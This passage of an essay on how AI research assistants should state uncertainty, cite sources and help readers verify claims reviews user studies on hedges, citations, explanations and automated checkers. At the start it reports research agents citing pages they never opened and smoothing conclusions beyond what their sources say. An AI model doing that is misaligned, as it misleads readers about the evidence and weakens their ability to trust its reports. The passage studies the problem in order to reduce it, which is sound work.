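The systems often hadn't read the pages they cited. Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited on ResearcherBench, and in 45 of 65 reports it opened none of them. It worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which is too short to include many of a paper's qualifications. The figures for the two Claude models are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues couldn't see how much of each page those models had received without opening it. QUEST opened the most pages, but it didn't receive their full text, because a second model read them and passed on only extracts that matched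 what QUEST was searching for.

### How far to trust the scores

GPT-5 was the judge. To check its scores, two of the paper's authors independently scored 73 claims without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-5 gave the same score as one of them on 56% of claims and came within one point on 93%, about as often as the two authors agreed with each other (58% and 96%). But when GPT-5 flagged a claim as materially smoothed, that same author agreed only 62% of the time. The shares in the table could therefore be too high, although GPT-5 may also have missed some smoothed claims.

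The human scores also suggest that the systems differ less than the judge's scores imply. On these 73 claims, the judge gave Luna an average of 1.71 and Gemini 3.04, a gap of 1.33 points. The human averages were 1.96 and 2.71, a gap of 0.75. The order was the same, and two judges from other companies also ranked Luna best and Gemini worst, so the ranking isn't just a GPT judge favouring a GPT system. However, the human check covered only Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini, and the ranking of the Claude models depends on the judge alone.

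SmoothScore uses only the documents a report cites, so a report that leaves out every contrary source can get a perfect score. It also penalises overstatement but not vagueness, so a report that called the evidence on every question "mixed" would probably score well despite being nearly useless.

### How to write a conclusion from many sources

Singha Roy and colleagues also tested a remedy on 61 of the questions. They gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the pages their earlier reports had cited and instructed them to state the setting of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, avoid conclusive language that the documents didn't warrant, and say when the evidence supported no conclusion. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions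 worked nearly as well alone. Instructions can't make an assistant report limitations it hasn't read, and Luna's share fell only to 26% when it had the instructions without the documents.

The new reports were 30–40% longer, so they take more time to read. The extra length seems worthwhile for the few conclusions the reader will act on, but not for every sentence of background.

Contrary evidence belongs next to the conclusion, because a reader who copies the conclusion into a slide will leave behind a limitations section that comes ten paragraphs later. ODNI's directive similarly requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information and assess plausible alternatives. The assistant should also state the conclusion's scope. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, suggests saying next to each conclusion which stronger claim the evidence does not support. This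 takes one extra sentence and blocks the most likely misreading. Li offers a conceptual framework and doesn't test whether this practice helps readers.

The assistant should also name relevant sources it left out and say why. Otherwise the reader can't tell whether the assistant rejected a source or never found it. The assistant only needs to mention sources that could change the conclusion.

Suppose that the assistant had also found an invented third trial, at an insurer called Ashby, where output per employee fell by 2%, and a fourth, at an accountancy firm called Dunmore, whose report it couldn't open. The sentence "A four-day week therefore raises output in office work" could then become:

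> Output rose in two of the three company trials of a four-day week that we could read. Output per employee rose by 6% at Northgate (software) and fell by 2% at Ashby (insurance). Calder (a call centre) handled 5% more calls, but we found no staffing figures for it. These trials do not show that a four-day week raises output in office work generally. We could not open the report on a fourth trial, at Dunmore (accountancy).

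The new version is about eight times as long as the original. A reader in a hurry can learn from the first sentence alone that the results did not all agree.

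## Telling readers what to check first and what they cannot check

Hardly any reader will check all sixty citations in a long report. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that readers also can't be relied on to pick out the doubtful ones. The assistant has a record of how it got each claim, so it can suggest which to check first.

### Choosing the claims to check first

The rule that a check should save more than it costs also gives a way to rank claims:

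*value per minute = chance of error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error ÷ checking time*

An assistant can apply it in five steps:

1. Write the conclusion in one sentence.
2. Ask of each claim whether the conclusion would change if the claim were false, and set aside those where it wouldn't.
3. Estimate the chance of error for the remaining claims.
4. Estimate how long the reader would need to check each one.
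5. Show the reader the three to five claims with the highest value per minute, with the passage for each.

The third step is the hardest, because a model's own confidence is a poor guide. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a 2026 paper on how models word risks, cites an earlier study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Those models are old, but it still seems safer to look for warning signs in the assistant's records. A claim deserves suspicion if the assistant inferred it, found it in only one source, read only a search excerpt, or found conflicting sources. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research results, uses similar signs. It sends a claim to a person if the claim has two possible readings, the checking tools disagree, or the result is inconclusive or negative. Claims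 that several different kinds of tool have proved need less attention.

In the four-day-week answer, suppose that Ashby's table shows a 2% fall in output but its summary calls output "stable". Suppose also that this gives the claim a 15% chance of being wrong, that an error would waste an hour, and that a two-minute check would always reveal it. The check then saves 9 minutes on average, or 4.5 for each minute spent. The Northgate quotation might have a 2% chance of being wrong and take half a minute to check, which saves 2.4 minutes per minute spent. The sentence about Ford drops out at the second step. The assistant could write:

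> The 2% fall at Ashby (report, page 7) is the claim to check first, because the table shows a fall but the summary calls output "stable". If the summary is right, none of the three trials found a fall.

Readers should be able to change the list of what to check first, because they may have a different decision in mind than the assistant assumed. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a tool for checking articles that contain data, an AI highlights claims, and readers can dismiss them or add their own. The AI can't remove claims that readers have added.

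### What a spot check can show

The list will miss errors that left no sign in the assistant's records, so it makes sense to check a few other claims at random. If a share *p* of the claims is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one error is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If 10% of a report's claims are wrong, a reader who checks five at random has only a 41% chance of finding an error, so a reader who finds none has learned little. A 90% chance requires 22 checks in a very long report, or 19 in a report with 60 claims.

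Long reports make this worse. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how far a reader should trust a whole report after a random check finds no error. Their formula is

*chance that a report that passes is reliable = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) × q)*

where *r* is the chance that the report was reliable before the check, and *q* is the chance that an unreliable report passes. The table assumes that *r* is 50% and that an unreliable report contains exactly two errors.

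| Claims in the report | Chance that an unreliable report passes five checks | Chance that a report that passes is reliable | Checks needed to raise that chance to 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

A reader who checks five claims in the 80-claim report and finds no errors knows barely more than before. If an assistant pads its answer with true but unnecessary sentences, the answer is more likely to pass such a check, and the reader learns less when it does. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either more checks for longer texts or a limit on length, but only the limit is realistic for most readers.

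A simulation using claims from fact-checking datasets confirmed the formula. The analysis assumes that the checker never makes a mistake and that all claims matter equally. The effect is much weaker when the number of errors grows with length. With 20% of claims wrong at every length, the chance that a passing report is reliable falls only from 82% to 76%. The problem is therefore worst for good assistants, whose long reports contain very few errors.

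Random checks are also a bad way to test a particular conclusion. If the conclusion depends on one claim out of 60, five random checks include that claim only 8% of the time. A reader with ten minutes should probably start with the assistant's list and use any remaining time to check random claims, mainly to find out how far to trust the assistant in general.

### Claims this reader cannot check

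Some claims may be true but can't go on the list because the reader has no practical way to verify them. What the assistant should write about such a claim depends on why the reader can't check it.

| Cause | What the assistant could write | What it could offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| No source found | "I found no source for this figure." | Where it looked, and who might have the figure |
| Private or paid source | "This comes from a paid report. I read only the abstract." | A free version, or the key passage |
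| Recalled claim | "This is from memory. I did not look it up." | A search phrase that doesn't contain the answer |
| Claim of absence | "I found no hospital trial in the two databases I searched." | The search terms, places and date |
| Forecast | "I expect this, but nobody can check it before 2029." | An observable test with a deadline |
| Value judgment | "I gave staff health more weight than output." | The answer under other priorities |
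| Beyond the reader's expertise | "Checking this takes training in statistics." | Code to rerun, a computer-checked proof, or the kind of expert to ask |

A *claim of absence* states that something doesn't exist or hasn't happened, such as "No trial has tested this in hospitals". The assistant can only report a failed search, so it should describe the search:

> On 3 June 2026 I searched PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov for "four-day week" and "compressed hours" with "hospital" or "nurse". I read the first 50 results in each and found no trial.

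A reader can repeat that search, or notice that it covers only English terms. A failed search is stronger evidence that no trial exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a trial exists, and the search would find an existing trial 80% of the time. After a failed search, the chance that one exists is still 17%. A second failed search that is equally good and independent of the first would reduce it to 4%, but searching the same database again with similar words would add much less. The assistant can test a search by checking whether it finds trials already known to exist. If a search for company trials misses Northgate, the fact that it found nothing about hospitals is weak evidence.

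A wider search can settle claims that a limited search leaves unverifiable. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit of research written by AI systems, in which a search with a fixed budget left 51 of 122 records from one system unverifiable. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, then settled at least 23 of the 51, finding evidence for some and discrepancies in others. If the auditors had treated "unverifiable" as "false", they would have rejected claims that had support.

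For a forecast, the assistant should name an event that would show whether it was right. Readers can't check "Four-day weeks will spread to hospitals" because it doesn't specify how many hospitals count as a spread. They could check "By the end of 2028, at least ten British hospitals will have moved a whole department to a four-day week." The assistant should also give a probability, though a single outcome is little evidence of whether a 70% forecast was reasonable. Readers need a record of many forecasts to judge that.

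Value judgments often come mixed with facts. "The four-day week is worth it even if output falls by 2%" contains a figure the reader can check and a preference the reader may not share. The assistant should separate the two and say when a different preference would reverse the recommendation.

When a claim is too technical for the reader to check, a computer can sometimes check it instead. For a long calculation, the assistant can supply the data and code so that anyone can rerun it and check that they get the same number. This catches a slip in copying the result but not a wrong input or an unsuitable method. For mathematics, the assistant can supply a proof written for a program such as Lean, which checks every step. A reader who can't follow the proof can still run Lean on it.

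That reader still has to know that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the English sentence in the report. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* handles this by translating the formal statement back into ordinary language and asking a person to review any translation that only partly matches the original sentence. The assistant also shouldn't claim more than the theorem states. Li points out that a proof checker can confirm that a result meets its formal conditions, but this doesn't establish anything about the physical world.

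### Four answers that one label would hide

An assistant could mark all of these claims "unverified", but the reader would then not know what to do next. Suppose a patient asks whether a herbal supplement interacts with a blood-pressure drug. The assistant might reach any of four results:

- "I found no source." The patient should ask a pharmacist, who may have better databases.
- "Sources conflict." The patient needs to see both sides and, if possible, why they differ.
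- "An interaction is probably unlikely, because two good studies looked for one and found none." The patient can read those studies and perhaps stop worrying.
- "Nobody can know this yet, because the supplement has been on sale for a month." More searching won't help, and the patient has to decide how much risk to accept.

A patient who sees only "interaction unverified" may assume there is probably no interaction. That assumption is reasonable in the third case but could be dangerous in the other three.

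To tell these cases apart, the assistant has to look for evidence against a claim as well as for it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) presents a system that does this. A language model gives each retrieved passage one score for supporting the claim and another for contradicting it. The system uses 2,000 claims whose evidence people had already labelled to set a separate cut-off for each score. It chooses the cut-offs so that, if the retrieved pages contain supporting evidence, there is a set probability, such as 90%, that it will show at least one supporting passage. The same holds for contradicting evidence.

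One of Jenkins and Cardei's test claims was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and 40,627. The system listed the first as support and the second as contradiction. A tool that looks only for support would not have shown the conflict. When they tried the system on a different dataset, it fell short of its target by up to 12.7 percentage points. If the search finds no real evidence, the system may still give a verdict based on a passage that merely looks relevant.

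The assistant should compare dates, places and definitions before it reports a conflict between sources, because some conflicts disappear on closer reading. Two pages with different rules may both be right, one for Scotland and one for England. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

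### Which expressions of doubt change what readers do

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, tested ways of expressing doubt on 404 people, who answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from an AI search engine, four right and four wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

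| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Microsoft, where most of the research team worked, now includes first-person hedges in its design guidance but warns that they can backfire and need testing with real users.

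The hedges were placed at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped largely because the AI was wrong half the time. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. By these figures, hedging at random helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time (3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4)). For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These are rough numbers from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that an assistant with 10% of its claims wrong would do slight harm by hedging at random. It has to hedge the claims that are more likely to be wrong.

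People also interpreted the first-person and impersonal wordings differently. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limits of the AI, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed poor or conflicting information, or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). An assistant could therefore write "I found no source" when its search fell short and "The studies disagree" when the evidence is unclear.

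Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested different opening phrases and found that people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. The 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be noise, but the 64-point gap between "not sure" and "fairly sure" is too large to be noise.

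Confidence labels seem to have less effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. In eight interviews, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to.

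More detailed displays can even discourage checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. When the display coloured individual words by uncertainty, people agreed with the AI more often than without it (73.0% against 67.4%). When it showed a score for each step of the reasoning, they clicked links on 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and searched the web less. No display made people more accurate. The scores came from an older model and were often overconfident, so better scores might help. The displays differed in design as well as detail, so either could explain the results.

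It seems better for a research assistant to explain why it is unsure than to say how unsure it is. A reader who sees "I'm 70% confident" has to guess what the number refers to, whereas "The only source is the company's own report" identifies the problem and what would fix it. This is a judgment, since none of these experiments compared the two approaches.

### Too many flags, or too few

A sceptic might object that if the assistant flags every claim, readers will ignore the flags, and if it flags only some, they will assume it has verified the rest.

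Good evidence supports the second worry, at least for news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. MIT News reports that the researchers ran two online experiments with 6,739 US residents, and that putting "Verified" tags on true stories removed this effect.

Warning readers about everything can make them doubt accurate claims. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes two studies in which a general warning about misinformation made people believe accurate headlines less. In one of them, corrections of specific false headlines had no such effect. A line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes is also a general warning.

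It is less clear that flags on AI answers make the unflagged ones look verified. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges. That fits the objection, but the extra agreement seems to have come from right answers. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people who saw impersonal hedges answered correctly 32.8% of the time, almost the same as the 33.0% for people who saw no hedges. People who saw first-person hedges answered correctly 43.6% of the time in those cases, so those hedges may have made them more careful in general. Kim and colleagues didn't test any of these differences.

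Readers are also justified in trusting unflagged claims somewhat more. Suppose a report has 60 claims, six of them wrong, and the assistant flags five claims, three of which are wrong. Only three of the other 55 are wrong, so their error rate is about 5.5% instead of 10%. The harm comes when readers assume that rate is zero. If the assistant flagged all 60 claims, nine out of ten flags would be false alarms, and readers would be right to ignore them.

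The assistant can reduce the harm by marking what it has checked as well as what it doubts. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people rated how much they trusted true and false texts. Without a label, they trusted fluent false text about as much as true text (6.28 for false, 5.78 for true). With a "Made with AI" label, the ratings were 5.04 for false text and 6.70 for true text. With a sidebar showing the share of verified claims, they were 3.93 for false text and 8.08 for true text. Since the sidebar changed people's trust this much, an inaccurate one would probably mislead them just as effectively.

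A mark should therefore name the check behind it. "Quotation matches page 12" is something software can establish, but "verified" could mean almost anything. The assistant can explain the unmarked claims once, at the top of the report:

> A second model judged that each unmarked claim is supported by a passage in its source. I did not check whether the sources are right.

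## Whether checking aids help people catch errors

A link, a preview or an automatic verdict helps only if it makes people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Many studies measure trust or satisfaction instead, and these can rise while people's decisions get worse. For example, a new display might lead people to accept 90% of right answers instead of 85%, but also 70% of wrong answers instead of 50%. They would trust the answers more but also believe many more errors.

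### Citations that few people open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and each participant saw them with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, found by searching Google for the finished answer, while others got random links taken from other people's questions.

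People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations didn't raise trust more than one did. According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when the links were random, but the detailed results are less clear. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. The study counted a citation as checked if someone only held the mouse over its number to see the web address, which people did for just under 10% of the cited answers. When they had checked random links, their average trust rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

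People also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. This may be because people check answers they already doubt, which is the explanation Ding and colleagues favour, so the result doesn't show that checking reduces trust.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults rated answers from Google's AI search to nine fixed questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. References raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and the evidence for even that small effect is not very strong (p = 0.03 in the stricter of two tests). Replacing one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference to people's trust, their willingness to share the answer or the time they spent on it.

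Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invented or broken. Their experiment supports a somewhat narrower claim, because they changed only one link per answer and left any others unchanged. They counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating scales, so it is impossible to tell from the data how many people clicked the bad link.

Neither experiment measured whether people believed right answers and rejected wrong ones, but they show that citations can make an answer look better to people who never open them. A bad link can have the same effect until someone opens it, so an assistant that adds citations without checking them may gain undeserved trust.

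### Sources and explanations side by side

Some of the researchers who tested hedges also ran an experiment on sources and explanations, and this one did measure decisions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 people eight questions each, with answers from an AI called Theta. They published their analysis plan in advance. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (the correct answer is no).

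Theta was wrong half the time. Each of its answers appeared either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one.

| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
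| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

With sources alone, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones. The increase in accepted right answers could be due to chance, but sources clearly had different effects on acceptance of right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. When people had both sources and an explanation, most of the improvement in rejecting wrong answers disappeared.

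People's confidence is a bad guide to whether an aid helped them, as the last column shows. When Theta was wrong, every aid, including the explanations that led more people to answer wrongly, made people more confident in their final answer. People also rated Theta's justification about as highly when its explanation supported a wrong answer (5.51 out of 7) as when it supported a right one (5.52).

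Even with sources, participants failed to reject most of Theta's wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people rejected its answer in 37.0% of the cases where they opened a source, compared with 24.2% of the cases where they had sources but opened none. They also spent about a minute longer on questions where they opened a source (2.1 minutes against 1.1). People chose for themselves whether to click, so the difference may partly be because more careful participants were more likely to open sources.

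More surprisingly, people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though Kim and colleagues had checked the linked pages and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate. This may be partly because of how they collected the links. For each wrong answer, they asked the AI search engine Perplexity why that answer was correct, so the pages may have covered the right subject without plainly refuting the error. An assistant that writes its answer first and then looks for sources does much the same thing.

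These results are compatible with those on trust. A citation makes an answer look well founded, whether or not the answer is right and even if the reader never clicks the link. The evidence it offers helps only if the reader opens the page and the page bears on the claim. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral mainly measured how answers looked to people. Kim and colleagues gave people good evidence and measured what they decided, so they could detect a benefit. None of the three studies measured how often people accept wrong answers that have bad links, although that combination is probably the most harmful.

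### Why a persuasive explanation does harm

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims were hard because other people had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. There were five groups of 16 workers. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw, respectively, ten Wikipedia passages; an explanation in which GPT-3.5 gave its verdict and reasons; one GPT-3.5 argument for the claim and one against it; and both the passages and the explanation.

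The table shows how often each group judged the claims correctly. It splits them by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right, even for groups that never saw the verdict.

| What people saw | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

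Across all claims, people judged 74% correctly with GPT-3.5's explanation, 73% with the passages, and 59% without help. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people with its explanation did worse than people without help. People with the explanation would also have done slightly better overall by copying GPT-3.5's verdict every time, since it was right about 78% of the claims.

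Participants who accepted wrong explanations often wrote that the explanation was convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. With only the passages, readers have to work out for themselves whether the claim holds. If they rely on an explanation instead, they accept any mistakes in it along with its conclusion.

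One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The number of wins was correct, but he ranked fifth. When asked to argue for the claim, GPT-3.5 repeated both the number and the false rank and attributed them to Wikipedia. The correct number probably made the false rank more believable, and some participants accepted it.

The argument against that claim included the correct rank, so people who saw both arguments had some reason to hesitate. Across all the claims that GPT-3.5 judged wrongly, showing both sides raised the share of correct judgments from 35% to 56%. But it lowered the share from 87% to 73% on claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly, because GPT-3.5 could also write a good argument against a true claim. Participants mostly chose the side that sounded more convincing, which depended on the writing as well as the evidence.

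Showing the passages together with the explanation didn't solve the problem either. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people judged 54% of claims correctly with the passages alone and 43% with both. With only 16 people per group, that gap could be due to chance. However, Kim and colleagues found a similar drop, from 31.8% to 23.1%, when they added an explanation to sources. Two experiments with different questions and models therefore suggest that adding an explanation makes the evidence less helpful.

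Among the people in Si's experiment who saw only an explanation and rightly rejected it, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (41%). For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, then named the Massachusetts town where Hughes died and the New York cemetery where he was buried.

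Theta made the same kind of mistake. It answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at roughly half. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so something else about those three questions could account for the difference.

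If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will lose one of the few clues that helped them catch errors. An assistant that finds a contradiction in its own draft should therefore work out the answer again. If it only removed the contradiction, for instance by deleting the two population figures, the answer would still be wrong and readers would be less likely to notice.

### Where to put the evidence

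Since most people don't open sources, designers have tried to bring the evidence closer to the claim. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) compared four ways of doing this. They had 372 people write a short essay, with help from an AI that cited web pages, on a policy question such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. Each participant had to exchange at least four messages with the AI and cite at least four sources.

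All four displays showed each source's title, website and a snippet of text, but in different places. The *collapsible list* stayed hidden until someone opened it. The *hover card* appeared when someone held the mouse over a citation. The *footer* listed all the sources below the answer, and the *sidebar* put each source next to the sentence that cited it.

| Display | Times people opened a source | Total seconds spent reading sources |
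|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover card | 1.2 | 23 |
| Footer | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar | 2.6 | 52 |

The figures are averages per person for sessions in which the AI showed about 26 citations. People opened the fewest sources when a hover card showed the details, and the most when the details were hidden. So people can end up reading a preview instead of the source. This is fine if the preview contains the passage that supports the claim, but readers may settle for a title and a general snippet, which don't let them check the claim.

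The display had no detectable effect on trust or confidence. He and Liu also had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. The more citations the AI gave, the better the sidebar group scored relative to the group with the collapsible list. By their estimates, the sidebar group scored lower when there were few citations and higher when there were more than about 18. That figure is imprecise because the estimates are heavily rounded and the number of citations depended partly on what people asked. The pattern suggests that a sidebar suits answers with many sources better than answers with few.

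The experiment can't show whether any display helps people catch errors, because the researchers planted no false claims and didn't record whether participants noticed mistakes in the AI's answers. A participant could combine sources skilfully in an essay and still repeat an error from the AI.

Kambhamettu and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they tested the display that sorts excerpts for and against each claim. Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, spent ten minutes examining one AI-written claim with the display and ten minutes on another with a tool that answers questions about papers. The evidence on both claims was complicated, so a good reader would want to change their wording. After each task, the students rewrote the claim from memory.

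A doctoral student in the field graded the revisions without knowing which tool had been used for each. Revisions written after using the display scored higher for factual correctness (4.13 against 3.07) and for faithfulness to the evidence (4.00 against 2.87). They also made up six of the eight revisions that mentioned evidence on both sides. One student said that with the other tool, the user had to think of questions from the opposing side.

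The students also remembered more of the evidence, answering 51% of recall questions correctly after using the display and 17% after using the other tool. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was unfair because they had picked the questions by going through the display's list of excerpts. The graded revisions are better evidence, though they come from one grader, two claims and a small group of people who already knew how to read papers.

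Slobodkin and colleagues found that citing short passages also saves time, but this helps people catch errors only if they use the time saved to check more claims and notice what is wrong.

### Automated checkers

A second model can check every citation in a report, which no reader will do. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes such a checker for people who review scientific papers. The software finds each sentence with a citation, downloads the cited paper and has a language model pick out the relevant passages. The model then labels the sentence "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not enough information". A typical run took 11 minutes for a manuscript with about 60 claims. At three minutes per claim, a person would need three hours.

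On eight manuscripts, the checker agreed with a human annotator 71% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the checker was too cautious. For 25 of 118 claims (21%), it chose "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported". At that rate, many of its flags would be false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims lack support, and that the checker flags nine of them along with 21% of the other 90. It would then raise 28 flags, 19 of them false. A reviewer who finds that two in three flags are wrong may start to ignore them.

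The checker also needs the full text of each source. In a separate test, it found the full text for 58% of 992 references, but for only 35% of those in biomedicine. Reviewers who tried it reported that it sometimes answered "not supported" when it could read only the free first pages of a paywalled paper. It should have reported that it couldn't read the full paper.

Eleven experienced reviewers tried the checker and, in a survey, gave its usefulness a median rating of 6 out of 7. They were reluctant to accept a "supported" verdict without looking for themselves, and they strongly agreed that they would recheck a "not supported" one. These answers describe intentions, and nobody measured whether the reviewers caught more bad citations with the checker than without it. A proper trial would put false citations into manuscripts and compare how many reviewers catch with and without the checker.

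The experiment by Si and colleagues gives some idea of how reviewers might respond to an automated checker. GPT-3.5 in effect served as one: it was given the evidence and generated an explanation of whether each claim was true. When its verdict was wrong, people followed it about 65% of the time. Reviewers would probably be more careful, because they know the field and the checker shows them the passage. But a reviewer who rechecks only the negative verdicts will miss any bad citations the checker has passed.

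A second model used to check the first can also repeat its mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are wrong. If the checker misses a fifth of errors at random, two errors remain. But if five of the ten come from a cause that affects both models, such as a misleading page they both read, the checker misses all five and one of the other five, so six errors remain. Both models may also have learned the same common mistake from their training data, which is especially likely if they are copies of the same model.

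Some evidence suggests that an AI and its checkers can make errors for the same reasons. When the search in Si's experiment missed part of the evidence needed to judge a claim, GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 68% of the time instead of 80%, and people who read the same passages also did worse. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, false documents misled both the agents that wrote reports and the agents that checked them.

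A checker is therefore most useful if it reads the cited page itself instead of relying on the writer's notes. For important claims, it should also search for contrary evidence. Finding the right passage is part of the difficulty. When Mocan and colleagues tested the model behind Ref Verifier on 100 claims, it was right 73% of the time when they gave it the relevant passages, but 64% when it used the top-ranked passages from its own search. Using a checker model from another developer may reduce shared errors further, but it won't help if the cited page is wrong.

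### Choosing an aid when the assistant is usually right

Theta was wrong half the time and GPT-3.5 about a fifth of the time. A good assistant today should be wrong less often, which changes the balance between aids. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had the explanation did 8 points better than people who had the passages when GPT-3.5 was right, and 19 points worse when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of claims that the AI gets right, explanations lead to more correct decisions overall when

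*8 × a > 19 × (1 − a)*

which is true if *a* is above about 70%. For an assistant that gets 950 of 1,000 claims right, people with explanations would accept 76 more right claims than people with passages, but also about 10 more wrong ones. Explanations are then the better choice unless accepting a wrong claim costs more than eight times as much as rejecting a right one. For the release date of a film it probably doesn't, but for the dose of a drug it easily could.

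The calculation assumes that people would treat a better assistant the same way, but they would probably check it less and so catch an even smaller share of its errors. The calculation also leaves out the time that explanations save, which counts in their favour.

A research assistant could use both aids, depending on the claim. For background, a short explanation with a link is enough. For a claim where an error would have serious consequences, the assistant could show the passage first and give its own reading only when asked. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest placing sources above explanations. None of these experiments tested either arrangement, but both would let the reader see the evidence before the assistant's explanation.

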